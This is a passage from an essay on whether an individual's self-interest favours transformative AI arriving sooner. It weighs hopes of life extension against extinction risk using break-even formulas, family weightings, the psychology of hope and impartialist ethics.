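An extra year would benefit the 80-year-old only if it lowered the risk from 20 per cent to about 12. Ordinary progress of 10 per cent a year is far too slow for that. But Bostrom guesses that risk would fall faster at the start of a pause once AGI exists, and at that rate the first year would lower it to about 11 per cent. She should therefore oppose an extra year of slower development before AGI, but could support a year's delay afterwards if developers spent it testing the finished system before releasing it.

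## What self-interest includes besides years of life

All the calculations so far measure how well a life goes by counting its good years. Kulveit objected that people also care about their children, the survival of the world and being able to understand it.

Häggström thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. This is a guess, though it fits the Pew survey in which most American adults did not want treatments that would let them live to 120. But the question also asks people to gamble with everybody else's life, so they might refuse because they think the gamble is wrong, not because they think it would be bad for them. Asking about an operation that risked only their own life would be a better test.

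Häggström imagines a defender of the calculation replying that people are confused about what they really want. He thinks that imposing such a gamble on people for that reason would be unacceptable paternalism. This objection doesn't apply to someone working out their own interests, because they aren't overruling anyone. But they do need to know whether the other things they want are part of what is good for them.

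### Whose happiness counts as yours

On a pleasure theory, your daughter's happiness is good for you only if it affects how you feel. If you wrongly believed she was happy, you would lose nothing. If AI killed everybody instantly, you would lose your own future pleasures, and everyone else's deaths would add nothing to that loss. Family still affects the quality weights, because years spent among people you love are better. A cure that reached you but not your family could give you a very long life with a lot of grief.

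On a desire theory, you can benefit directly when your wishes for your daughter or for humanity come true, even if you never find out. But a theory that counts every desire is too broad. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears about it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Counting every desire would also make self-sacrifice nearly impossible, because someone who died for a cause would be getting what they most wanted.

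Some desire theorists count only desires about a person's own life toward self-interest. A parent's wish for the children they raised to flourish plausibly qualifies. The wish for humanity to survive qualifies more clearly for someone who has spent a career trying to protect it than for someone who merely thinks its survival would be good.

Objective-list theories can count loving relationships and an understanding of the world as part of a person's self-interest. In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom argued that AI could help people understand more, by explaining things better and perhaps by enhancing their minds. He added that most people already live among devices and institutions they don't understand. That is a good answer if people want to know how things work, but a weaker one if they want to judge for themselves how their society is run, because they might have to take the AI's explanation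 on trust.

### If humanity did not outlive you

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) makes the best-known case that people depend on humanity continuing without them. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after you die. He imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You won't experience the collision, but Scheffler thinks that few people would be indifferent to it, and infers that things other than our own experiences matter to us.

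He also thinks that many activities would seem less worthwhile. A cancer researcher might lose motivation because a cure could be decades away, and because even a cure found tomorrow would help people for only a short time. The same reasoning applies to much political activism, environmental protection and construction.

The asteroid also kills your family and friends, which might be enough to explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but there will be no more children. He expects apathy and despair even then. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of the lectures, if Scheffler is right, our confidence that others will survive us does far more to make things matter to us than any belief in a personal life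 after death.

People live good lives knowing that they will die, but perhaps they could not if they knew that humanity would die with them, which seems to reverse the longevity argument. An AI catastrophe would differ from Scheffler's cases, though, because if it killed everyone at once, nobody would spend decades in despair. You would still be worse off beforehand if you expected it, and on some theories your life would also have gone worse because your work came to nothing. A successful AI might let you live to finish some long projects, but it might also finish them without you.

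Several philosophers doubt that people ought to react as Scheffler predicts. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, points out that most people's jobs, hobbies and goals are mainly meant to benefit people who already exist. He imagines Alice, an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that everyone has become infertile. The sculpture was always going to melt by dawn, and the same guests will enjoy it just as much, so it is hard to see why it should now be worth less. People whose projects do lose their point could take up equally meaningful ones. Timmerman accepts that people could rightly regret the loss of future generations, because the world would contain less good than they had believed, even if nobody's own life went worse. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, also argues that value and meaning might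 survive both scenarios.

Another problem is that humanity will eventually die out, as Scheffler acknowledges. If every generation's activities needed a later generation to give them value, the last generation's would have none, so neither would those of the generation before it, and so on back to ours. In his Boston Review piece on Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston asks whether life would then be a Ponzi scheme. One possible reply is that people need humanity to last for a good while after them, but not forever.

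Together, these objections make it unlikely that a worthwhile life always depends on humanity's survival. But humanity's survival may still be one of the things that can make your life go better, and you can add that benefit to the break-even formula.

Let *h* be the value to you of humanity outliving you, measured in years of your own life. Without AI, assume that humanity survives, so you get 40 years plus *h*. AI either kills everyone or leaves you with an average of 40 + 1,360*s* years plus *h*, where *s* is again your chance of the long life if AI goes well. The break-even risk is

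1 − (40 + *h*)/(40 + 1,360*s* + *h*).

| Value to you of humanity's survival (*h*) | *s* = 100% | *s* = 10% | *s* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 77% | 25% |
| 40 years | 94% | 63% | 15% |
| 400 years | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 9% | 1% |

If you would die today to prevent human extinction, you might put *h* at 40 or more. But you might do it out of duty rather than to make your own life better, and then your willingness is weak evidence of how high *h* is. Even at *h* = 40, the break-even risk stays high for anyone confident of the cure. It falls much further for someone who doubts the cure, or who cares more about humanity's survival than about their own remaining decades.

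The table exaggerates the effect if humanity would face a risk of extinction anyway. Someone with *h* = 400 and a 10 per cent chance of the long life has a break-even risk of 24 per cent. That rises to about 38 per cent if AI would otherwise arrive after their death and carry a 20 per cent risk of extinction. If the risk is the same whenever AI arrives, humanity's survival no longer affects the comparison and the break-even risk is back to 77 per cent. A person who cares about posterity therefore has little reason to prefer that AI arrive after their death unless the delay would make it safer.

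### How much people care about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people think extinction is much worse than a catastrophe that humanity survives. In a preliminary survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent said human extinction would be bad. In the main experiment, 1,251 British participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

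Someone who thinks mainly about the victims should choose the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who thinks mainly about humanity's lost future should choose the second, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. The researchers also varied the question, and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. These are the shares who chose the second difference:

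| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Most people apparently focus on the immediate deaths unless they are prompted to think about the future. Schubert and colleagues caution that these answers may not be people's considered views. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. So were people who work on or support reducing extinction risks, and 86 per cent of them chose the second difference without prompting.

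The infertility version is close to Scheffler's second case. Fewer than half the participants in either country thought the loss of the last 20 per cent of fertile people was worse than the loss of the first 80. This is some reason to doubt that nearly everyone values humanity's continuation as much as he suggests. But the question was about how bad the outcomes are, not how the participants would feel about their own lives if no more children were born.

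*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of concern and restraint. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of people said that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. Asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When a different group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

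People ranked extinction prevention low even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to reach 30 per cent for prevention to become the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

Both studies measured judgements about the world or public policy. Neither gives a figure for *h*, because someone can think extinction is terrible without it making their own life go worse. But the results are evidence against the extreme assumption that people don't care about extinction at all.

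In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant argued that people act as if they care much less about future generations than they say they do. People are having fewer children, political debate is mostly about the living, and emissions keep rising after decades of talk about climate change. Bostrom similarly said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people not yet conceived. Oliver Habryka replied that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and nuclear waste storage for centuries. He was confident that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive could expect a happy life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on the present population and may even leave future generations worse off by running up debts.

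Birth rates are poor evidence of how much people care whether humanity continues. A couple can want it to continue and still have one child or none, because their decision makes almost no difference to its survival. Climate policy is poor evidence for a similar reason, since each country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but receives only part of the benefit. Governments' behaviour does show that present wants often outweigh concern for the future, but not that people are indifferent to extinction. Habryka is right that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

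### A grandmother and her grandson

Family ties are easier to include in the calculation because the people you love have life expectancies too. They also make an ordinary death different from extinction, even if you count only your own interests. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic model of how the two risks affect people's impatience, treats having children as a partial hedge against your own death. If your children outlive you, some of what you care about survives, but children are no hedge against extinction because they would die too.

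Suppose a 70-year-old woman has about 16 years left and her 10-year-old grandson has about 70. If a successful AI would certainly give them both 1,400 years, counting his years equally with her own lowers her break-even risk only from 99 to 97 per cent. If each has only a 1 per cent chance of the long life, counting his years lowers it from 46 to 24 per cent. It falls further, from 24 to about 14 per cent, if she wants him to have a happy life of ordinary length and sees no benefit in centuries for him.

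He makes a bigger difference to when she should want AI to arrive. Suppose AI is ready now, with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that each year of delay cuts the risk by a tenth. A successful launch gives both of them 1,400 years. The waiting rule and the life table from the discussion of timing then give these dates, depending on how much a year of his life counts for her compared with a year of her own:

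| Weight on her grandson | Best wait | Her chance of the long life | His chance of the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 years | 80% | 83% |
| Half as much as herself | 3.4 years | 80% | 86% |
| As much as herself | 5 years | 78% | 88% |
| Twice as much | 7 years | 75% | 90% |
| Five times as much | 11 years | 64% | 93% |
| Only he counts | 30 years | 3% | 97% |

A five-year wait shows how the rule works for two people. After five years, the risk has fallen to about 12 per cent, and waiting another year would be worth about 1.2 percentage points to each of them, ignoring the chance of dying during that year. He is very unlikely to die that year, so he keeps nearly all of the gain. If she is still alive, she has a 3.2 per cent chance of dying that year, which turns the gain into a loss of about 1.7 points. She has an 89 per cent chance of surviving the first five years, so the loss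 counts for about 1.5 points today. With equal weights, her loss is now larger than his gain, so they should stop waiting.

Five years is far closer to her preferred date than to his. Most of the safety gains that matter to him come early, and each further year harms her more than the last. If she loves him as much as herself, she should accept a delay of a few years, but she has no reason to raise his chance from 88 to 97 per cent by giving up nearly all of her own.

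The answer also depends heavily on how quickly AI becomes safer. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, waiting would help him so little that she should want AI launched at once, unless she cared about him nearly six times as much as about herself.

### Do parents and children cancel out?

Bostrom thinks concern for relatives might be "roughly a wash", because care for children is a reason for delay and care for parents is a reason for speed. He finds the effect of friendship equally hard to judge, because the very old may have outlived many of their friends and the very young have not had time to make many.

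For a planner who adds up everyone's interests, he is right if everyone is loved equally. The planner counts each person's years once for that person and again for each person who loves them, so equal love raises everyone's weight by the same proportion and leaves the best date unchanged. But people probably care more about their children than their children care about them, which gives the young more weight and moves the best date later. In the example, if the grandmother cares twice as much about her grandson as about herself, and he cares half as much about her as about himself, both should want to wait seven years instead of five.

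For an individual, concern for parents and concern for children need not cancel out. Many people of 70 have children and grandchildren but no living parents, so love for their family gives them a reason only to want transformative AI later. A childless person of 40 whose parents are still alive has a reason only to want it sooner.

Even someone with both may feel a much stronger pull in one direction. Consider a woman of 40 with a 10-year-old son and a 70-year-old mother, using the same 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress, and suppose she gives anyone she counts the same weight as herself:

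| Whose years she counts | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Only her own | 15 years |
| Her own and her son's | 18.5 years |
| Her own and her mother's | 5 years |
| All three | 7 years |

Counting her son's interests makes the date only about three years later, because her own interests already favour a long wait. Counting her mother's makes it about ten years earlier, because her mother might not survive a long wait. Counting both relatives equally cuts the wait by more than half. A middle-aged person who loves their parents and children may therefore have more reason to want AI soon than if they cared only about themselves.

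## Whether the hoping itself does a person good

A man of 60 could hope for transformative AI for 25 years and die before it arrives. AI would not have lengthened his life, but the hope might still have made those 25 years better or worse. Hoping for an event can make someone less happy even if the event would be good for him. For example, he might benefit from a cure for ageing but lie awake worrying that he will miss it. Conversely, if AI is going to kill him at 70, its arrival is bad for him, but ten years of pleasant hope may still have been good for him.

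How good hoping is for you depends partly on your theory of what makes a life go better. A hedonist counts the pleasure of hoping as a benefit whether or not transformative AI ever arrives. On a desire theory, hoping can make you worse off, because it may strengthen a desire that then goes unfulfilled.

### What it is to hope

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017), the standard account is that you hope for something if you want it and think it possible but not certain. You can therefore hope for something you consider very unlikely. For example, you can hope for a cure for ageing and still expect to die at 80.

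The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004), thinks this describes only a superficial kind of hope. His opening example is a life-extending drug. People may badly want one by the time they reach their sixties, and have an open mind about whether it will come, without pinning their hopes on it. Pinning their hopes on it would mean acting as if the drug were coming, or at least had a good chance, and continuing to do so as the evidence grew stronger or weaker.

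Pettit compares this kind of hope to precaution. Someone who has agreed to pay a builder $100,000 may sensibly budget for $110,000 without believing the work will cost that much. Hope guards against losing heart in the same way that the larger budget guards against an overrun. Pettit denies that such hope involves self-deception, because people can openly admit they are acting on an assumption they don't quite believe.

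The philosopher Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually act as if their chances were better than they are. They treat the chances they have as good enough to justify hopeful activities, such as working towards the outcome, daydreaming about it or looking forward to it. On her view, hope is rational as long as these activities serve the person's own ends.

In *Hope*, Bovens (2021) adds mental imagery to the standard account. A fan who would like Lana Del Rey to play in her town, but hardly ever thinks about it, isn't hoping for a concert. She would have to spend some time imagining it. Critics reply that someone in despair can also picture what they want.

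How hoping for transformative AI affects a person depends less on which theory of hope is correct than on what their hoping involves. If they only want transformative AI to come and think it might, the hope will hardly affect them. If they often imagine the centuries ahead, it can affect their mood, and if they act as if AI were coming, it can affect their savings.

### Comfort and near misses

Imagining what you hope for is pleasant, and Bovens thinks it can give people a rest from their troubles and the strength to carry on. Imagining it can also show them what they really want. He describes a journalist who hopes for a Pulitzer Prize, realises that the prize mattered only as a form of recognition, and decides that doing useful work matters more. Someone who daydreams about the 23rd century may discover that they mostly want to stay healthy and see more of their children, and they can do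 something about both now.

But hope tends to bring fear with it. The Stoic philosopher Seneca compared the two to a prisoner and the guard handcuffed to him, and advised people to do without either. *Do not miss the cutoff for immortality*, a post on LessWrong, shows how hoping to live forever can bring the fear of missing the chance. It asks readers to imagine 14 billion years of growing complexity, and then missing immortality by 200 years, by 20 years or by a single day.

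On the narrow account of self-interest, missing transformative AI by a day is no worse than missing it by 200 years, though it feels worse. People mind losing something they had more than never having had it, and Bovens suggests that they can become attached in the same way to things they have only imagined. A woman who dies at 85 after years of picturing herself at 500 loses no more life than a neighbour who never thought about it, but she may spend her last years feeling robbed.

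High hopes can spoil even a good result. Someone who had hoped for more might be disappointed if AI cured most cancers and gave her ten extra healthy years, even though that would be one of the best things ever to happen to her.

The philosopher Gabriel Marcel thought that hopes for a particular outcome were the most likely to end in despair. A patient who hopes to be well by a certain date may despair when the date passes, whereas one who accepts that not everything would be lost without a cure can go on hoping. This seems good advice for an 80-year-old, though Bovens doubts that people have much control over what they hope for.

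### Predicting AI just in time

Hope might also lead people to expect AI too soon. The best-known version of this idea is the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes, who collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers. She compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn 70, and the two reportedly matched every time. But the story is third-hand, as the writer Kevin Kelly heard it from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

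In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which implied a date for human-level AI, to test whether people expect it to arrive just before their own deaths. They found no evidence of this, but people of all kinds tended to predict that it was 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong's post *AI timeline predictions* describes how Sotala compared the dates in 37 predictions with the years in which the forecasters could expect to die. Only 6 predictions, or 16 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over a century, about 4 would have fallen that close by chance.

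A commenter on the post found that 31 of 65 predictions put AI's arrival within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 80. After removing repeat predictions by the same person, the count was 19 of 46. These counts are probably too low, because the commenter included forecasters of unknown age only if their date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then.

AI Impacts used a later version of the same collection and found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the number of years until their predicted date. If wanting AI to arrive in time to save them had shaped people's forecasts, older forecasters would have expected it much sooner than younger ones, but they expected it only slightly sooner. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had produced another of that paper's conclusions, that experts and non-experts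 make similar forecasts. The correlation with age doesn't depend on that conclusion.

So the law in its strict form is probably false for human-level AI. This only partly reassures someone who hopes AI will save their life, because many of the forecasters may not have had that hope. AI Impacts suggests that wishful thinking could be stronger for events that would directly save people from death, such as copying minds into computers. Hope could also make everyone's forecasts too early by the same amount, which a comparison of old and young forecasters would not detect. AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

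Another bias comes from who makes forecasts. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, notes for readers of Bostrom's 2014 book, calls this a worse problem than the Maes–Garreau law, because people who choose to think about AI for a living are more likely than others to believe it is important. People who expect AI soon also have more reason to talk about it in public. So someone who spends their evenings on forums about living forever will read many early dates, even if everyone there is honest. To check your own forecast, you could ask whether you would give the same date if you were 20 years older.

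### Underestimating the danger

Bovens thinks hope makes wishful thinking harder to resist. One of his explanations is that hoping sometimes does improve your chances. If you hope to jump over a creek, you may jump better. People then wrongly extend this to things they can't influence, such as the weather on the day of a picnic. Most people likewise have little influence over whether AI is safe.

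A person who is confident of the cure has little need to play down the danger. With a 10 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, their break-even risk is 77 per cent, so they can accept an alarming estimate and still hope for AI. Someone who gives the cure a 1 per cent chance is more tempted to do so, because their break-even risk is about 25 per cent and an honest look at the evidence might persuade them that they are better off without AI.

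A hopeful person may also want AI too soon. If the risk from launching AI is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a 55-year-old does best to wait about eight years, which gives an 86 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy AI's benefits. If hope makes the risk look like 5 per cent, the best wait seems to be only one year, but launching then would lower that chance to about 82 per cent.

Fear can distort people's estimate of the risk in the other direction, since it keeps their attention on what they could lose. Bovens recommends balancing hope and fear. Pettit's kind of hope may also help, because it lets people keep their spirits up without changing their estimate.

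### Looking after yourself

The hope can help a person most by leading them to take better care of their health. Suppose a 55-year-old's better habits cut her risk of dying by a quarter at every age. On the life table used for timing, her chance of being alive in 2050 would rise from 65 to about 72 per cent. For a 30-year-old, the same reduction in risk would raise the chance only from 95 to 96 per cent.

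If AI arrives in 2050 with a 20 per cent risk of killing her and a 10 per cent chance of a cure if it doesn't, those seven percentage points are worth about eight years of life on average. By comparison, a hope that made each of her remaining years 1 per cent more enjoyable would be worth about three months. On a plain count of years, the effect on her habits matters far more than the effect on her mood. If she discounts later years at 3 per cent, it is the other way round, with less than a month from the habits and about two months from the mood. (Better habits would also give her some extra ordinary years if AI never came.)

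Hope can also make people careless. Bovens warns that someone who hopes a mark on their skin is harmless may not get it checked. In a footnote, *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* considers the argument that getting very fit has little point if superintelligence will soon cure nearly everything. The author decides to stay healthy anyway, in case AI takes much longer than expected. To people who think doom is so likely that they may as well take risks they enjoy, the essay responds that even a small chance of survival is worth protecting.

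The opposite mistake is to become too careful. Each year of a hobby with a one-in-100,000 annual chance of killing you shortens your expected life by about three and a half hours if you have 40 years left, or about two and a half days if you expect 700 years on average. Many people would still accept that for something they love.

### Saving and putting things off

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) points out that people who expect transformative AI have reason to save less, whether they expect the best outcome or the worst. An economy that grows by 30 per cent a year because of AI will be about 14 times as large after ten years. People who expect to share in that growth will want to spend more now, since extra money will mean much less to them later. People who expect AI to kill everyone will also want to spend more now, since they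 won't be alive to use their savings. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates, so the paper proposes watching long-term rates, after inflation, for signs that investors expect transformative AI.

Data from inflation-linked bonds and forecasts for 89 countries support the link between growth and interest rates. This evidence is about how whole markets respond to expected growth, so it doesn't establish whether people who hope for AI save too little for their own retirement.

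Such a person could easily go wrong, because there are other outcomes:

| What happens | What your savings are worth to you |
|---|---|
| AI kills you before you retire | Nothing; you should have spent them |
| AI makes everyone rich | Very little |
| AI makes its owners rich and takes your job | Perhaps your only income |
| Transformative AI doesn't arrive before you retire | As much as they always were |

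Not saving is the riskier choice, because you could be poor for decades if you turn out to need the money, whereas saving unnecessarily means missing some holidays. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* models its pseudonymous author's future and puts the chance that AGI kills them at 35 per cent and the chance that they live to see ageing solved at 43 per cent. That leaves 22 per cent for everything else, which could include an ordinary old age.

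The economists' argument is also about what people expect, and you can hope for something without expecting it. Hope becomes a problem when people pin their hopes on AI in Pettit's sense and plan as if it were coming. His precaution is a better model for planning a pension. You can hope that AI arrives and still budget as if it won't, just as you would budget $110,000 for the builder.

Postponing children can be harder to undo than a gap in your savings. A woman of 32 who waits for AI before starting a family would be about 38 if it arrived in October 2032, 48 if it arrived in 2042, and 56 if it arrived in 2050. AI might extend fertility as well as life, but she would then be relying on two treatments to arrive in time. Putting off children because you expect AI to kill everyone comes more from fear than hope.

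Hoping for a better life elsewhere doesn't have to distract people from the one they have, though the novelist and philosopher Albert Camus complained that it does. The essay's author, for example, expects superintelligence to change every part of human life, and concludes that people should enjoy their relationships and feelings now, while life is still familiar.

### Being there to see it

The same author calls it natural to want to see what they regard as the most important transition since intelligent life appeared on Earth. This hope doesn't depend on a cure, and it can be fulfilled even if AI turns out badly.

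You can add it to the break-even formula. Let *w* be the value to you of seeing AI arrive, measured in years of your own life, and suppose that you get it whether or not AI then kills you. With *s* again as the chance of the long life if you survive, the break-even risk is

1 − (40 − *w*)/(40 + 1,360*s*).

| Value of seeing it (*w*) | No chance of a cure | *s* = 1% | *s* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
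| 0 years | 0% | 25% | 77% |
| 1 year | 3% | 27% | 78% |
| 10 years | 25% | 44% | 83% |
| 30 years | 75% | 81% | 94% |

Curiosity makes little difference unless it is very strong. You could judge your own *w* by asking how much of your life you would give up to be present. Many people might give up a month to see what becomes of humanity, and a few might give up a year. Someone who would give up ten years can reasonably accept a considerable risk even with no hope of a cure.

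The table sets the break-even risk too high for curious people, because an AI that killed everyone without warning would leave them nothing to watch. If only survivors get to see anything, a *w* of 10 years with no chance of a cure gives a break-even risk of 20 per cent instead of 25. Curiosity is also no reason to hurry, since any date within your lifetime will do and a safer AI would let you watch for longer.

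### One person's hope and the date

Hoping for transformative AI doesn't change when it arrives or how much danger a person faces from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bovens's view that hope can be valuable even when it can't help bring about what you hope for, because imagining good things for people is part of loving them. A grandmother who pictures her grandson healthy at 200 doesn't make that any more likely, but picturing it may still be good for her.

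Hoping alone is good or bad for a person depending on how it makes them feel and how it changes the way they look after themselves and plan their life. Once they take a job at an AI company, invest in one, or vote for a politician who promises to speed AI up, the risks to other people matter too.

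## Weighing one's own interest against everyone else's

If an 80-year-old goes beyond hoping for transformative AI and joins an AI company to speed it up, her success would affect the prospects of eight billion people, most of whom can wait longer than she can, and of everyone who might be born later. How much this should trouble her depends on how far her interests diverge from theirs.

### One person's date and humanity's

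Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom lists among the forerunners of his own, is about when humanity as a whole should launch a superintelligence. The launch might destroy humanity, though safety work makes that less likely each year. Until the launch, something else might destroy humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus. A successful superintelligence would end that background danger. If the background danger is *λ* a year, the chance that humanity survives both is

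e^(−*λt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

for a launch after *t* years, where *p*₀ is the starting risk and *r* the safety progress rate, as before. Waiting stops being worthwhile when another year of safety work removes no more danger than another year of exposure adds:

*r* × *p* = *λ* × (1 − *p*), or *p* = *λ*/(*λ* + *r*).

This rule has the same form as the waiting rule for individuals, but it uses humanity's chance of going extinct this year instead of a person's chance of dying this year from any cause. The individual's rule also has a small term for the extra year of ordinary life, which is negligible for humanity. If the background danger of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, humanity should launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent.

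The table starts from a launch risk of 20 per cent and uses those two rates for everyone. The last column gives humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.

| Whose interest sets the date | Chance of dying this year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 80-year-old's | 5% | none | 20% | 80.0% |
| A 55-year-old's | 0.5% | 8 years | 9% | 90.7% |
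| A 30-year-old's | 0.09% | 20 years | 2.4% | 95.6% |
| Humanity's | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% | 96.2% |

A 30-year-old is about as likely to die this year as humanity is to go extinct. But the 30-year-old's risk rises with age and humanity's does not, so a selfish 30-year-old would want to launch transformative AI nine years sooner than is best for humanity. Launching on that earlier date would lower humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point, compared with 16 points for the date that suits a selfish 80-year-old. On these numbers, the serious conflict is between the old and everybody else, including people not yet born.

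The best waiting time depends heavily on the background danger. If that danger is half a per cent a year, roughly what Alexander's admittedly fake numbers imply, humanity should wait only 14 years and launch at a risk of about 4.5 per cent. The 30-year-old would face the same extra danger, so their own best wait would fall to about 12 years.

Binder concluded that because selfish actors' interests differ from humanity's, better safety techniques could sometimes make extinction more likely. Suppose a government in a crisis thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed each year. For its own sake, it would launch its AI at any risk of extinction below about 32 per cent. If the risk is 40 per cent, it holds back, and the crisis may pass. If somebody then publishes a technique that cuts the risk to 30 per cent, the government launches at once, even though waiting would have been far better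 for humanity.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) opens with an apparent argument for haste. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness might conclude that technology should advance as fast as possible.

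Bostrom concludes the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point adds ten million years on average. He therefore thinks one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so it matters very little by comparison.

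By that standard, a gain of 16 percentage points easily justifies waiting 29 years. The only reason to stop waiting after that is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime.

Bostrom thinks the argument works for goods other than happiness, such as friendship, beauty or noble character, provided that more of them is always better and that they count for about as much if they come later. The argument also assumes that creating new lives makes the world better, which many people doubt, and that the safety gained now will last. If humanity will probably destroy itself within a few thousand years anyway, cutting the risk by one percentage point today is worth far less than ten million years of delay.

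### Sidgwick, Scheffler and strict impartiality

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do when their own good conflicts with everyone else's. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick held that it is reasonable to seek your own greatest happiness, and equally reasonable to seek the happiness of all, because nobody's good matters more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. He found no higher principle to rank the two, and thought the conflict could be resolved only if there was a God who made sure that people never lost by doing right.

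On Sidgwick's view, the 80-year-old may hope that AI arrives in her lifetime. She would not be irrational either to hasten it at the risk of harming other people or to hold back, and the people she would endanger have excellent reasons to stop her. She can therefore learn very little from Sidgwick's view about what she may do to them.

Derek Parfit objected in *On What Matters* (2011) that Sidgwick ignored how much was at stake on each side. If reason couldn't rank your own interest against everyone else's, it would be rational to let a million people die to spare yourself a minute's discomfort. The 80-year-old stands to gain centuries of life, which is a much stronger reason, but the losses to other people are also much larger than in Parfit's example.

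In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler defended a compromise in which people may give their own interests more weight than other people's, up to some limit. You may finish your novel even if you could do slightly more good by volunteering at a hospital, but you may not let a child drown in order to finish it. On this view, a private hope is clearly permissible because it does not harm anyone else.

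Hastening AI goes beyond any limit Scheffler could plausibly have had in mind. Suppose an AI is ready that has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone, and that another year of work would reduce the risk by a tenth. If the 80-year-old gets it launched now instead of next year, she gains about 28 years of life expectancy. At the world's present death rate, the average person alive loses about 20 years. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year of her life would have to count about six billion times as much as a year of anyone else's to justify this.

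Having little influence doesn't excuse her. If one employee could hasten AI by only a minute, her own gain would shrink in the same proportion as everyone else's loss, so the ratio would still be six billion.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a further problem for Scheffler in 1984. If a permission to favour myself lets me keep $10,000 that would have saved a stranger's life, it seems to let me kill a stranger for $10,000 as well. Most people think that harming somebody needs a much stronger justification than failing to help. Scheffler's view can allow for this if the permission covers only failures to help. The 80-year-old would then be allowed to spend her savings on herself instead of on AI safety, but not to bring forward a dangerous launch.

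Under strict impartiality, she may not give her own interest extra weight. She should want whichever date is best overall, even if she will be dead by then. A perfectly impartial person would not, for example, wish for a launch tomorrow at 20 per cent risk. But she can still hope that safety work succeeds in time to save her, since that would be good for everyone. And if her hope has no effect except to make her happier, an impartial person who values happiness should approve of it.

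Strict impartiality can also require haste. If the launch risk will not fall any further and the background danger remains, each additional year of waiting endangers humanity without making the launch safer. It would then be selfish for a healthy 30-year-old to prefer to enjoy a few more ordinary years first.

She can work to make AI safer under all three positions. If safety work halved the launch risk every year instead of cutting it by a tenth, humanity's best wait would fall from 29 years to about 7. The 80-year-old would also want to wait nearly a year and a half, so the two preferred launch dates would be less than six years apart. Someone who hopes to see transformative AI in their lifetime can therefore act on that hope by helping with safety, which also benefits everyone else.

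### When speed is altruistic

The person-affecting view, which gives no weight to creating new people, makes it easier to justify speeding up AI. On this view, someone who does so may be helping billions of people while making themselves worse off.

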